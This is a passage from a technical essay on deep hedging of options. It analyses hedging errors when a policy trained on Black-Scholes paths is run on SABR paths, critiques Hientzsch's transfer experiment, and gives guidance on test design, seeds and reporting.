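The volatility risk and the rebalancing error add up, but the other three causes all act through the hedge ratio, and the formula squares their sum, so they can reinforce or offset each other. For example, a network that held 0.01 of a share too many would make up for most of the missing correction, and its training error would reduce the spread. A tester who wants separate figures has to choose an order in which to measure the causes. One way is to run Bartlett's delta, the practitioner delta, the Black-Scholes delta at the initial volatility, and the policy on the same paths, and attribute each increase in mean-square error to whatever changed between one hedge and the next. Using the same paths removes most of the sampling noise from the comparisons.

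Trading costs complicate the last step. When trading is expensive, a well-trained policy trades less than delta hedging requires in order to save costs, which explains part of its distance from Bartlett's delta. The formula still gives the variance added by trading less, and the tester has to weigh it against the trading costs saved.

### When the wrong model costs more

The 2% gap depends on how often the trader rebalances, how volatile volatility is and how long the option runs. The variances from volatility risk, the missing correction and the outdated volatility are all proportional to v²T². The rebalancing variance, S²σ²Δt/8, doesn't depend on v or T, and for a short-dated option with daily rebalancing it hides most of the effects of the model.

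Hagan and colleagues fitted v = 76% to one-month swaptions. With that v, the gap between the 20% Black-Scholes delta and Bartlett's delta for the 30-day call grows from 2% to about 4%. For a one-year option with the original v, the gap is about 12%, although the first-order formulas are rough over a year. With continuous trading, the gap cannot exceed 13% at ρ = 0.5, whatever v and T are.

None of these gaps is large. If a policy has a much wider spread than Bartlett's delta on a 30-day option with moderate v and ρ, neither the missing correction nor the missing volatility is likely to be the cause.

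### When a misspecified hedge still covers the payoff

Much of the theory of hedging with the wrong model is more about whether the account will be large enough to cover the option than about how much the account varies. El Karoui, Jeanblanc‐Picquè and Shreve (1998), in *Robustness of the Black and Scholes Formula*, consider a seller who assumes that volatility depends only on time and the stock price, while the true volatility is unknown and random. If the assumed volatility is always at least as high as the true one, the seller's model price is at least the true price, and the model's hedge is certain to cover the option.

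The reason is visible in the daily error. A seller who charges the price at a constant assumed volatility σ̂ and holds the corresponding delta earns ½ΓS²σ̂² per unit of time as the option's time value decays, and loses ½ΓS²σ_t² to the actual price moves. With continuous trading, the total is

final account − payoff = ½ ∫₀ᵀ Γ_t S_t² (σ̂² − σ_t²) dt.

A call has a positive Γ, so if σ̂ is never below σ_t, the integral can't be negative. The argument fails for payoffs whose Γ changes sign, such as a digital call.

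The formula also gives an independent check on the breakdown of the variance. With σ̂ = 20% and σ_t following SABR's random volatility, the mean square of the integral is 0.033, which equals the 0.026 from volatility risk plus the 0.007 that the 20% Black-Scholes delta adds.

A hedge that always covers the payoff can still produce gains that vary from path to path. Suppose the true volatility is a constant 20%, and the seller prices and hedges the 30-day call at 25%. With continuous trading, the seller never loses and gains 0.57 on average, the difference between the 2.86 charged and the price of 2.29 at 20% volatility. But the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.19, because Γ is large on paths that stay near the strike and small on the others. Hedging at 20% would leave no spread. The 25% hedge is therefore robust by El Karoui and colleagues' criterion but worse than the 20% hedge by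 the mean-square criterion, and a seller who made the same trades after charging only 2.29 would lose on many paths.

With daily trading, the seller's gain is also no longer certain. *Effectiveness of Hedging Strategies under Model Misspecification and Trading Restrictions* starts from the same one-sided result and studies what happens when the seller can trade only at intervals. In the example, the rebalancing error raises the standard deviation to about 0.4, so the seller still loses on roughly one path in ten despite an average gain of 0.57.

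SABR doesn't meet El Karoui and colleagues' condition for any constant σ̂, because its volatility has no upper limit. With v = 0.475 and volatility starting at 20%, volatility rises above 25% at some point on about 9% of 30-day paths. In most stochastic-volatility models, the cheapest strategy that never loses money on a sold call is to buy the whole share.

A different hedge needs a weaker condition. *Conservative delta hedging under transaction costs* (2011) describes, for the case without costs, a strategy that replaces the remaining time in the Black-Scholes formula with a remaining budget of variance. The seller fixes the budget at the start, for instance 0.25² × 30/365 = 0.0051, subtracts the price's realized variance as it accumulates, and holds the Black-Scholes delta for the variance that remains. For a payoff with positive Γ, the account covers the option whenever the total variance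 over the option's life stays within the budget. Volatility can be far above 25% for a few days if it is low enough during the rest of the month. Total variance exceeds this budget on only about 0.2% of the SABR paths, while volatility exceeds 25% at some point on 9% of them. The seller still has to charge 2.86 to start the hedge.

When prices can jump, the guarantee holds only on average. *Robustness of Delta Hedging in a Jump-Diffusion Model* (2019) calls a delta hedge robust if its account exceeds the payoff in expectation, which happens when the assumed volatility and sensitivity to jumps are both at least as high as the true ones. This definition allows the hedge to lose sometimes, because a hedge that never loses is much more expensive. But if the price has no drift, the account's average value depends only on the starting amount, so the guarantee depends on the price the seller charges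 and would hold equally for a seller who bought no shares.

### How much a wrong model costs in practice

Studies that measure the spread of hedging errors reach conclusions that seem to conflict. *On the Performance of Delta Hedging Strategies in Exponential Lévy Models* (Denkl, Goy and colleagues, 2009) finds that the Black-Scholes hedge does surprisingly well in markets with jumps. The paper covers models in which the price can jump and returns over separate periods of equal length are independent and follow the same distribution. Its method expresses the option's payoff as a mixture of powers of the final stock price. The expected value of each power has a simple formula in these models, and the delta hedge is a mixture of the same kind. The mean-square hedging error is then a double integral, which a computer can evaluate without simulation.

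This method covers delta hedges from any model in the same family, but not hedges from a neural network, because the network's output does not have the same form as these deltas. It also works when a hedge derived from one model in the family is used in another.

Denkl and colleagues' first market uses parameters estimated in earlier work from Deutsche Bank's share price. For a three-month at-the-money call with continuous trading, the root-mean-square error was 11.3% of the starting capital for the best possible hedge and 11.8% for the Black-Scholes hedge, which made the Black-Scholes error 4.7% larger. The gap grew when they gave the price a stronger drift, which the Black-Scholes hedge ignores.

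The second market, fitted to option prices, had much more violent jumps. Its daily returns had an excess kurtosis of 62, against 3.4 in the first market. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme moves are, and is zero for a normal distribution. The model delta is the rate at which the model's own option price changes with the stock price. For an at-the-money call, the mean-square error was 12.57 for the best hedge, 14.68 for Black-Scholes and 16.41 for the model delta. Measured by standard deviation, Black-Scholes was 8% worse than the best hedge and the model delta was 14% worse.

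So a hedger who knew the right model and used its delta did worse than one who used Black-Scholes. Similarly, in SABR, the delta that Hagan and colleagues published in 2002 has a larger first-order error than the practitioner delta. A model's delta gives the response to a small change in price with everything else fixed. The variance-optimal hedge comes from a regression on all the price moves that occur, including jumps, so it also reflects the volatility changes that come with them. Knowing the correct model therefore does not guarantee a good hedge, and the benchmark for a policy should be the variance-optimal hedge, not the deployment model's delta.

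Denkl and colleagues advise caution about the second market because they computed its errors with probabilities inferred from option prices, which may not match how often real price moves occur.

Branger, Krautheim and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Under Model Mis-Specification*, are more pessimistic. Models with random volatility, jumps or both can fit the same option prices about equally well, so a trader can easily pick the wrong one. They find that the resulting hedging error can be economically significant for delta hedges, minimum-variance hedges and hedges that also neutralize vega. Like Denkl and colleagues, they note that a simple Black-Scholes hedge performs surprisingly well, and they try to explain why. They also compare the errors a hedger actually makes with the errors the hedger's own model predicts. The two distributions differ substantially, and the difference depends particularly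 on whether the hedger's model includes random volatility. A hedger who trusts the model can therefore seriously underestimate the risk.

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the error with. The perfectly trained Black-Scholes policy on the 30-day call has an actual standard deviation of 0.403. That is 2% above the best hedge, the comparison Denkl and colleagues make, and 12% above the 0.36 predicted by the policy's own training model, the comparison Branger and colleagues make. The two comparisons differ far more with continuous trading, where the training model predicts no error but the actual standard deviation is 0.18. A seller needs the first comparison to decide whether to replace the policy, and the second, which shows how far the training model understates losses, to decide how much capital to hold against them.

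Di Nunno, Khedher and Vanmaele (2013), in *Robustness of quadratic hedging strategies in finance via backward stochastic differential equations*, offer the most reassuring result, but for a narrower question. They start from a price with infinitely many small jumps and replace the jumps below a size ε with a continuous random motion of the same variance. They then give each model its own quadratic hedge and ask how far apart the two hedges are.

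The mean-square differences in the hedge's value, the amount held in stock and the cost of local risk-minimization are all at most a constant times the mean-square difference between the two models' payoffs. As ε shrinks, the payoffs converge and so do the hedges. For mean-variance hedging, the convergence proof covers the value and the amount held in stock, and only when the parameters of the price process aren't random.

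The theorem doesn't give the size of its constant, so a tester can't use it to work out how large the error will be for a given ε. It also compares two models that are close to each other, with the same drift and total variance, and Black-Scholes and SABR are close in this sense only when v is small. Similarly, in the 30-day budget, the extra variance of the 20% Black-Scholes delta is about 0.031 v², which vanishes as v goes to zero but is not small for every v. Finally, the theorem concerns exact optimal hedges, so it doesn't cover the errors of a trained network.

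Two policies can also have the same variance in the training model but different variances outside it, so a tester cannot choose between them on in-model variance alone. *Endowment assurance products* studies life insurance contracts that pay out at death or on a fixed date. It compares hedges that use different bonds and minimize variance under an assumed model of interest rates and mortality. Under that model, all the hedges have the same expected cost and the same variance. When the true model differs, their expected costs all change by the same amount but their variances differ, which makes the choice of bonds crucial.

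The average hedging error is also an unreliable guide to model errors. Economists have used its sign to test whether option buyers pay a premium for protection against changes in volatility. Branger and Schlag's *Can tests based on option hedging errors correctly identify volatility risk premia?* shows that the test works for a large class of stochastic-volatility models if trading is continuous and the model is correct. With discrete trading and a misspecified model, which no study of real data can avoid, the test may give the wrong answer. One possible cause is drift in the stock price, which makes any error in the hedge ratio earn or lose money on average.

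## Reading the published test: trained on Black-Scholes, run on SABR

Hientzsch's transfer test is a short experiment near the end of a study that mainly compares two hedging agents (trained policies, in reinforcement learning terms). One agent was trained through whole simulated paths and the other by the actor-critic method. Hientzsch first tested both on new paths from their own training models, and those results limit what the transfer test can show.

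### The option and the two agents

The study grew out of earlier work on the same two kinds of agent. In *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, Fathi and Hientzsch (2023) trained them to control the mean and variance of each day's profit and simulated only Black-Scholes markets. Hientzsch's later study, for which Fathi wrote the code, instead uses the squared hedging error at expiry and adds the SABR model.

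The option is the 30-day call from the earlier examples. The listed drift is 5%, and the trading cost is 0.1% of the value traded. On the last day the agent pays the cost of selling its remaining shares as well as the option's payoff. Leaving out this selling cost changes the problem, and *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) warns against comparing values across the two conventions.

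Both agents have the same three inputs (time, stock price and current holding) but differ in almost everything else.

| | Whole-path agent | Actor-critic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hientzsch's label | Deep-QH | RL-QH |
| Networks | One small network per trading date | One actor and two critics |
| Hidden layers | 10, 15 and 10 neurons | 32 and 64 neurons in each network |
| Possible holdings | Any number of shares | Between 0 and 1 share |
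| Learning rate | 0.001, falling during training | 0.0001 |
| Dropout | 25% | None listed |
| Training | 50,000 episodes | 50,000 episodes |

Dropout switches off a random quarter of the neurons at each training step. Large networks often benefit from it, but in a layer of ten neurons it makes the hedge ratio noisy during training, which may account for part of the whole-path agent's extra spread.

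### How the second-moment critic finds a hedge

The actor-critic agent adapts a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose only critic, Q, estimates the expected sum of future rewards. Hientzsch adds a second critic, K, which estimates the expected square of that sum, and the actor looks for the holding with the lowest K.

Suppose trading is free and the agent holds a shares today. Today's reward is then aΔS. If Q′ and K′ are the critics' values for tomorrow, expanding the square gives

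K(a) = a² E[ΔS²] + 2a E[ΔS · Q′] + E[K′].

This is a parabola in a, with its lowest point at

a = −E[ΔS · Q′] / E[ΔS²].

When the price has no drift, the expected sum of future rewards is minus the option's value, so this is Föllmer and Schweizer's regression formula for the hedge ratio. In effect, the Q critic learns to price the option, and the hedge ratio is the slope of that price against the stock price. If the slope is wrong by 0.1, the best holding computed from the critics is wrong by 0.1 of a share.

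In practice, a small hedging error changes the values the critics estimate by only a small fraction. The rewards contain no premium, so their sum averages −2.29. On the first day K is therefore about 5.4, of which 5.2 is the square of that average. Holding 0.1 of a share too many for one day raises K by 0.1² × 1.1 = 0.011, or 0.2%. An error of 1% in the K network would hide this difference if the error varies with the holding.

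*Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* had already used a similar pair of critics, for the expected cost and the expected squared cost. In its experiments, training went much worse when the payoff arrived only at the end than when each day's reward included the change in the option's value. This may be because, with daily option values, the rewards sum to zero on average and K on the first day is only about 0.13, so the same mistake of 0.1 of a share raises K by 8%. Hientzsch describes rewards with daily option values but did not use them, because training ran without them and the agent then needed no option prices.

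Another possible weakness is how fast the critics' targets change. Each critic's target for today uses copies of the networks that slowly follow the current weights. Fathi and Hientzsch explain that training can become unstable if the target changes as fast as the network being trained. Hientzsch sets the smoothing parameter to 10⁻⁵. If each update moves the copies that fraction of the way toward the current networks, they lag by about 100,000 updates. Information about the payoff has to travel back from the last day through one such lag per day, so the 1.5 million updates allowed by 50,000 episodes of 30 days are enough for it to travel back about 15 days. This is a rough count, since a network that takes time as an input can carry some of what it learns from one day to another. In the algorithm as Hientzsch writes it, however, the parameter multiplies the old weights, so the copies would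 match the current networks almost exactly, with effectively no smoothing. Either version could produce a badly trained agent.

The K critic also squares only future rewards, although the final squared error depends on past and future results together. The agent can reach the same stock price and holding on two paths after paying different amounts for its shares. Cherrat and colleagues therefore include the accumulated profit in the state, and they show that objectives such as expected shortfall require it in general. With no trading costs and no drift, Hientzsch's agent loses nothing by leaving it out, because expected future gains are the same for every holding. If the 5% drift was active in the simulations, the agent had a reason to hold extra stock. By the mean-variance formula, it would hold an extra 0.0125 of a share for each unit of the option's value, which is 0.03 on the first day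 and 0.06 when the option is worth 5. By a rough calculation, this widens the spread by less than a fifth.

### What Hientzsch found

On Black-Scholes paths without trading costs, the two agents and the delta hedge had very similar average results. The delta hedge's results were the most concentrated around zero, and the whole-path agent's were somewhat more spread out. The actor-critic agent sometimes made larger profits but also larger losses.

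Hientzsch repeated the comparison for options of 10, 60 and 90 days and for higher volatilities. The actor-critic agent's results were far more spread out than the others' at every maturity. Its average result was better than theirs at 10 days, and worse as volatility rose. Without trading costs, such differences in the average can come only from the drift or from chance in the test paths. The drift is a weak explanation at 10 days, when it raises the stock price by only 0.14 on average. The agent can hold at most one share, so an extra half share throughout would earn 0.07 on average.

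With trading costs, both agents beat delta hedging on average, and the whole-path agent's lead over the actor-critic agent grew as costs rose. At high enough costs, both agents had a heavier tail of large losses than delta hedging, as expected from policies that trade less to save money.

Hientzsch then trained both agents on SABR paths, with volatility hidden from them but visible to the benchmark, Bartlett's delta. The averages again agreed. Both agents had a larger variance than the benchmark, and Hientzsch suggests that the hidden volatility explains at least part of the difference.

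In the transfer test, Hientzsch took agents trained on Black-Scholes paths and ran them on SABR paths. The whole-path agent, the actor-critic agent and Bartlett's delta had very similar averages. The whole-path agent's results were more spread out than those of Bartlett's delta, though still tightly peaked near zero. The actor-critic agent's variance was very large, and Hientzsch calls it "dramatically larger" in the conclusion.

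These findings describe histograms. Hientzsch gives no standard deviations, number of test paths or results from repeated training runs, so readers can't calculate from the paper how many times wider one spread was than another.

The two SABR histograms also use different scales. Hientzsch attributes the agents' substantially larger spreads in the transfer test to the number of option contracts, which is one in that test and larger in the histogram for SABR-trained agents, but also reports that the spread of Bartlett's delta is the same in both. Changing the number of contracts should rescale all three hedges alike, so it cannot widen the agents' histograms and leave the benchmark's unchanged. Without a rerun of both tests on one scale, we can't tell from the comparison how much the agents lost by training on the wrong model.

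### Two readings of the parameter table

The table of SABR parameters gives a volatility of volatility of "0.95 %" and a correlation of "0.5 %". The first number is η, which is twice v. With the percent signs, v = 0.00475 and ρ = 0.005. Without them, v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, and the variance calculations for the 30-day call use these values.

| | Percent signs taken literally | Percent signs ignored |
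|---|---|---|
| Volatility after 30 days, on two paths in three | 19.97% to 20.03% | about 17% to 23% |
| Bartlett's correction on the first day | 0.0000014 of a share | 0.0136 of a share |
| Standard deviation of Bartlett's delta | 0.36 | 0.394 |
| Same, for a perfectly trained Black-Scholes policy | 0.36 | 0.403 |

(The standard deviations are calculations that assume no drift, free trading and daily rebalancing. They are not Hientzsch's results.)

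On the literal reading, the SABR paths are effectively Black-Scholes paths. Bartlett's delta then equals the ordinary delta, and the transfer test only repeats the first in-model test with a different benchmark formula.

The second reading is much more plausible. Keller-Ressel, whose formulas and notation Hientzsch adopts, sets η to 0.5 as a plain number, and *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* uses v = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4. Hientzsch also remarks that hidden volatility may explain some of the variance, which makes sense only if volatility moves. But the paper leaves the question open, so anyone reproducing the test has to choose a reading.

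Under either reading, or if only one of the two percent signs is a mistake, a perfectly trained Black-Scholes policy has a spread at most about 2% wider than that of Bartlett's delta. A difference that small would not be visible on a histogram.

### Why the actor-critic agent's spread was so wide

The change of model can't be the main cause of the actor-critic agent's wider spread. The agent already had a much wider spread than delta on Black-Scholes paths, where its training model was exactly right, and it had a wider spread than Bartlett's delta after training on SABR.

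Hidden volatility can't be the main cause either. With v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, it raises the standard deviation of a policy perfectly trained on SABR paths from 0.394 to only 0.401. A policy perfectly trained on Black-Scholes paths has a standard deviation of 0.403. So with ideal training, the agents in the SABR in-model test and the transfer test would have had nearly identical standard deviations, both within 2 or 3% of the benchmark.

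The remaining explanation is training error. If the actor-critic agent's spread was three times Bartlett's, for example, its hedge ratio must have been wrong by about 0.19 of a share on a typical day, whereas an ordinary change in volatility made the Black-Scholes hedge in the earlier example wrong by only 0.018. The same reasoning applies to the whole-path agent, although its errors were smaller. Any visible excess in its spread over Bartlett's must come mostly from the way it was trained, or from a bet on the drift if the simulated price had one.

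Neagu and colleagues provide independent evidence that this kind of critic is hard to train for hedging. They tried 81 combinations of settings for each algorithm. On validation paths, whole-path training beat the Black-Scholes delta hedge with 80 of them, while DDPG, the algorithm Hientzsch adapts, beat it with none. On test paths, whole-path training scored 0.81, the delta hedge 0.90 and DDPG 1.05, where a lower score is better. Whole-path training took 24 minutes and DDPG more than nine hours. Their market and score differed from Hientzsch's, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but the ranking is the same.

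Hientzsch presents the experiment as a comparison of reinforcement learning and optimal control. By Godin's classification, both agents are reinforcement learning, and the whole-path one is "actor-only", meaning that it has no critic. Under that classification, the experiment compares training with and without critics at one setting of each, so it doesn't show that critics must produce a wide spread. Hientzsch kept the actor-critic settings fixed across the experiments with and without trading costs, and asks whether other settings would control the variance better.

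Some findings hold under either reading of the parameter table. The actor-critic agent had the widest spread in all three settings, and the whole-path agent was closer to the benchmark. The averages agreed, which was nearly certain in advance. The test does not show that training on Black-Scholes paths makes a hedge much worse in a SABR market, because for this option the effect is too small for the experiment to detect. If the percent signs are literal, the experiment did not test a change of model.

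### The abstract, and what came after

In the abstract, Hientzsch writes that both approaches match the performance of the variance-optimal delta in the Black-Scholes model and of Bartlett's delta in SABR. The results sections support this only for the averages, because both agents had wider spreads than the benchmark in both models. The conclusion is closer to the results, but it calls the whole-path agent's variance "comparable" to the benchmark's, while the SABR section describes it as larger. Someone who reads only the abstract could think the wide spread appears only when the model changes.

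Nobody seems to have corrected or replicated Hientzsch's test. In January 2026 the economics index IDEAS listed no revision of the paper and two papers that cite it. One, by Hardik Routray and Hientzsch, is about making neural networks behave correctly at extreme inputs. The other, by Alok Das and Kiseop Lee, proposes a way to choose the structure of deep hedging networks. Judging by their titles, neither replies to the paper or repeats its test.

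## Designing and reporting a transfer test

A wide spread of hedging errors in a transfer test can come from a badly trained network, the wrong training model, or information the network never had. A single histogram doesn't show which. In a simulator, a tester can separate these causes by fixing the task, training and testing every policy in both models, adding a benchmark that uses only the information available to the policy, and repeating the training several times.

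### Fix the task before training anything

Every strategy needs the same option, hedging instruments, rebalancing dates, trading costs and starting amount, and the tester should choose in advance the score that ranks them. Small differences in this setup can look like differences in skill. A larger starting amount, for example, lowers the expected shortfall one for one. In *Deep kernel hedging*, Dupret, Hainaut and Motte (2026) let policies trained on squared error learn their own starting amount but fixed it at a Black-Scholes price for policies trained on expected shortfall, so the shortfalls of the two groups are not directly comparable.

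Rebalancing dates matter just as much when trading is expensive. Cherrat and colleagues hedged a 30-day call with a trading cost of 1%, first on ten dates and then on thirty. For the delta hedge, which ignores costs, the average loss over the worst half of outcomes rose from 4.96% to 5.74% of the stock price, while for a trained policy it stayed at about 4.2%. A tester who changes the dates and the price model together can't tell which caused the change in results. In *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, Sakuma (2026) trained networks on 64 trading dates and ran them on 252, and warns that the results don't show what networks retrained on 252 dates could achieve.

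The two price models should also have the same overall volatility, unless the test is about the effect of a different volatility. Cherrat and colleagues gave their three markets (constant volatility, random volatility and jumps) the same total variance, so that the markets differ only in the shape of the distribution.

Finally, the tester needs one set of paths for choosing a policy and another for reporting its results. Sakuma compared up to 27 versions of the hedging rules in each market, and the version that does best on any one set of paths does so partly by luck. Sakuma therefore chose the best version on five blocks of 5,000 validation paths and measured it on 20 other blocks.

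### Train in both models and test in both

The tester trains each policy once in the training model and once in the deployment model, then runs both versions in both models. This gives two in-model tests and two transfer tests per policy. The tester also runs the practitioner delta and the test model's variance-optimal hedge (Bartlett's delta in SABR) on the same paths.

To judge how the policy trained in A performs in B, the tester also needs a policy trained in B, which shows how well the same network and training method do with the right model. The difference in performance between the two policies in B is the loss from training in the wrong model.

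### Give one benchmark only what the policy sees

Bartlett's delta uses the current volatility, which many policies don't receive. The tester can build a version without it. Since the extra variance of any hedge is the squared distance from Bartlett's delta θ*, weighted by S²σ², the best hedge that depends only on the date and the stock price is

g(t, S) = E[σ_t² θ*_t | S_t = S] / E[σ_t² | S_t = S].

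The tester simulates a large set of paths from B, separate from the test paths. On each date, the tester sorts the paths into narrow ranges of the stock price and averages Bartlett's delta within each range, weighted by σ². The resulting table of hedge ratios is the information-matched benchmark. The amount by which its variance exceeds that of Bartlett's delta measures the effect of not observing volatility.

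A policy that takes past prices as input needs a benchmark that uses them too, for instance by also sorting the paths by recent realized volatility. Even the current holding gives a little information about past prices, because it depends on yesterday's price. Another approach is to give the network the volatility, as Cherrat and colleagues and Dupret and colleagues do on Heston paths. This is easier, but the comparison then includes the training errors of a second network.

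With trading costs there is no simple formula for the best hedge, so Cherrat and colleagues compute a reference by dynamic programming, working backwards from expiry on a grid of stock prices and holdings. They accept a reference only if its value on the grid is within 1% of the result of running the hedge on simulated paths. Some references failed this check, and a few learned policies scored slightly better than the supposed optimum. A no-transaction band is a benchmark that takes less computation. It lets the holding drift within a fixed distance of delta and, when the holding leaves the band, trades only enough to return it to the edge. Sakuma chose the band's width on the same validation paths as the learned policies' settings, and most of the learned policies' apparent advantage disappeared where traders could accept more risk.

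### An invented grid

Using the wrong model barely affects the 30-day call, so this example uses a 90-day call with strike and stock price at 100, daily rebalancing, no drift and no transaction costs. Model A is Black-Scholes with a volatility of 20%. Model B is SABR with the same starting volatility, v = 0.8 and ρ = −0.9. Two hypothetical networks, P and Q, take the date, the stock price and the current holding as inputs. On a typical day, P's hedge ratio is off by 0.015 of a share and Q's by 0.05.

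Every hedge in the table has an average hedging cost of 3.96 in A and 3.91 in B. The variance ratio is the variance of the hedging error divided by that of the best hedge in the same test model.

| Hedge | SD in A | Variance ratio in A | SD in B | Variance ratio in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-optimal hedge | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Same, without seeing volatility | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
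| Practitioner delta | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| P, trained in A | 0.39 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| P, trained in B | 0.54 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Q, trained in A | 0.62 | 2.85 | 0.85 | 2.39 |
| Q, trained in B | 0.72 | 3.89 | 0.76 | 1.93 |

(The first three rows use first-order formulas, which are rough at this v. The networks' rows add their errors to what perfect training would give.)

Testing a network in its own training model shows whether training failed. Q has nearly three times the best possible variance in A, where its model is exactly right and volatility is constant, so only poor training can explain the excess. P's variance in its own training model is 1.17 times the best possible, so it has learned that model well.

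P's failure is due to transfer. The version trained in A has a variance of 0.495 in B, against 0.357 for the version trained in B. The difference, 0.138, is the variance added by training in the wrong model. It makes P slightly worse than the practitioner delta, whereas the version trained in B easily beats that delta without volatility as an input. Transfer from B to A adds the same 0.138, because the two versions' hedges differ by the same amount in both markets. The ratio is higher in A only because the best hedge there has less variance.

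The second row shows how much missing information raises the variance. The benchmark without volatility has a variance 0.034 higher than the benchmark with it, a ratio of 1.11. P trained in B has a ratio of 1.19, so more than half of its shortfall against the best hedge comes from missing information.

Together these differences explain Q's result after training in A and testing in B. Its variance exceeds the best by 0.419, of which 0.247 comes from training, 0.138 from the model and 0.034 from information. The parts add up here only because the invented training errors are random.

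Subtracting variances is safer than comparing ratios across test models. Q's variance nearly doubles from A to B, but its ratio falls from 2.85 to 2.39 because the best hedge's variance rises even more in proportion. The lower ratio could be mistaken for an improvement.

### Repeat the training

A seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the random draws during training, so two seeds give two different networks. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates the spread across training runs from the spread across repeated trials of one fixed policy. In hedging, the spread across trials is the spread of hedging errors across price paths, which is the risk a trader bears after choosing a network. The spread across training runs is the risk of having chosen a bad network.

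Pooling the errors of all the networks in one histogram hides this risk. Suppose five seeds of Q, trained in A and tested in B, have standard deviations of 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.86 and 1.09. All five have the same average cost, so the pooled errors have a standard deviation of 0.85, as in the table. That figure doesn't describe the best or worst network well, and a trader will use only one network. It is better to report the average standard deviation (0.84), the spread between seeds (0.15) and the standard deviation of the worst seed (1.09).

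Fixing the random seed can make training repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), a study of simulated flight control, five training runs with the same seed gave identical learning curves, while five runs with different seeds diverged substantially on the same test episodes. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) fixes one global seed so that all its training objectives use the same simulated paths. This makes the comparison between objectives fairer, but it can't show whether their ranking would hold with another seed.

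The number of seeds needed depends on how much they differ. To detect a difference Δ between two training methods in 80% of tests, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (s/Δ)² ≈ 16 (s/Δ)²

seeds, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, works this out for a success rate with s = 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99. With Q's spread of 0.15, showing that a new training method lowers the standard deviation by 0.05 would take about 140 seeds for each method.

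Current practice is to use far fewer seeds. Cherrat and colleagues report the median of three seeds, and Dupret and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation across ten. In *Deep kernel hedging*, ten seeds were more than enough for the main comparison. For a one-month call and 1,000 training paths, the mean-square error was 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary deep hedging network and 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ for the paper's method, with spreads across seeds of 0.034 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.015 × 10⁻⁵. The ordinary network's spread was about 8% of its error with 250 training paths and 1% with 2,500, so the number of seeds matters most when data are scarce.

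The spread between seeds also depends on the training method. In Cherrat and colleagues' market with jumps, under a strongly risk-averse objective, the spread was 0.04% of the stock price for gradient descent through whole paths, and 0.40% and 0.57% for two methods that learn from random variations in the trades.

Using few seeds can also give false confidence. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari games, in which more than half of the comparisons between algorithms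 based on simple averages of five runs per game found a difference where none existed.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best 25% and worst 25% of runs before averaging. It ranks training methods more consistently, but a trading desk also needs to know how the worst runs performed.

### How many test paths

For n independent paths, the standard errors are

- mean: SD/√n
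- standard deviation: SD/√(2n) if the errors are nearly normal
- standard deviation in general: SD·√((k + 2)/(4n)), where k is the excess kurtosis.

With 10,000 paths, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 0.7% if hedging errors are normal and 1.7% if their excess kurtosis is 10. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% directly uses only 500 paths, and its standard error is about 1.2% even for normal errors.

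Running all hedges on the same paths makes comparisons much more precise, because the hedges share most of their error. For nearly normal errors with correlation r, the standard error of a variance ratio estimated from n paths is about 2√((1 − r²)/n) of its value. For the practitioner delta and Bartlett's delta on the original 30-day call, r² is 0.986. With 10,000 shared paths, the standard error is 0.24%, small enough to detect the 1.4% gap between their variances. With a separate set of 10,000 paths for each hedge, the standard error would be 2%, and matching the precision of shared paths would take about 70 times as many paths.

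Sakuma computes the difference between two policies on each of the 20 test blocks and derives a confidence interval from the 20 differences. This method works for any measure, including tail measures with no simple formula. In the least liquid market, one learned rule reduced the total reserve for trading, funding and margin costs by 4.2% compared with the reference band, and the reserve was lower in all 20 blocks. Sakuma notes that this interval holds only for the trained networks used, and separately reports that each of the three networks reduced the reserve, by 3.5% to 5.2%. On market data, where no fresh paths exist, a bootstrap that resamples the historical episodes replaces the blocks.

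More test paths don't reduce the spread between seeds. In the example of Q's five seeds, each standard deviation estimated from 50,000 paths has a sampling error of about 0.003, roughly a fiftieth of the spread between seeds. Training a sixth network would be a better use of computing time.

### What to report

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises keeping training curves apart from final test results and adding tail measures for safety-critical tasks. For a hedging policy, a useful table gives the following for each combination of policy, training model and test model:

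- The mean hedging error, with its standard error. A mean far from the benchmark's suggests a drift, trading costs or different starting amounts.
- The standard deviation across paths, averaged over seeds, with the spread between seeds beside it.
- The MSHE, which also counts a systematic shortfall.
- The variance ratio to the benchmark on the same paths. Zernikov reports its logarithm, which makes doubling and halving the variance equally large in size.
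- Expected shortfall over a stated share of the worst outcomes.
- Turnover, the total value of shares bought and sold, including the first purchase and the final sale. For daily delta hedging of the 30-day call it is about 270, or 2.7 times the stock price. Multiplying it by a proportional trading cost gives the money spent on trading.

Reading one of these columns alone can mislead. In Sakuma's three markets, a seller who never hedged needed almost no reserve for trading costs, but had 7 to 10.6 times the expected shortfall of the reference band.

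A transfer test also needs to report the variance alongside the variance ratio. In 2023, Zernikov's learned policy had 1.69 times the variance of the Black-Scholes hedge, its worst ratio in nine years. But option prices that year followed the index so closely that the Black-Scholes hedge left very little variance, 0.049 in the paper's units. The policy's variance was about 0.083, lower than the Black-Scholes hedge's in most other years.

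### Choices that change the ranking

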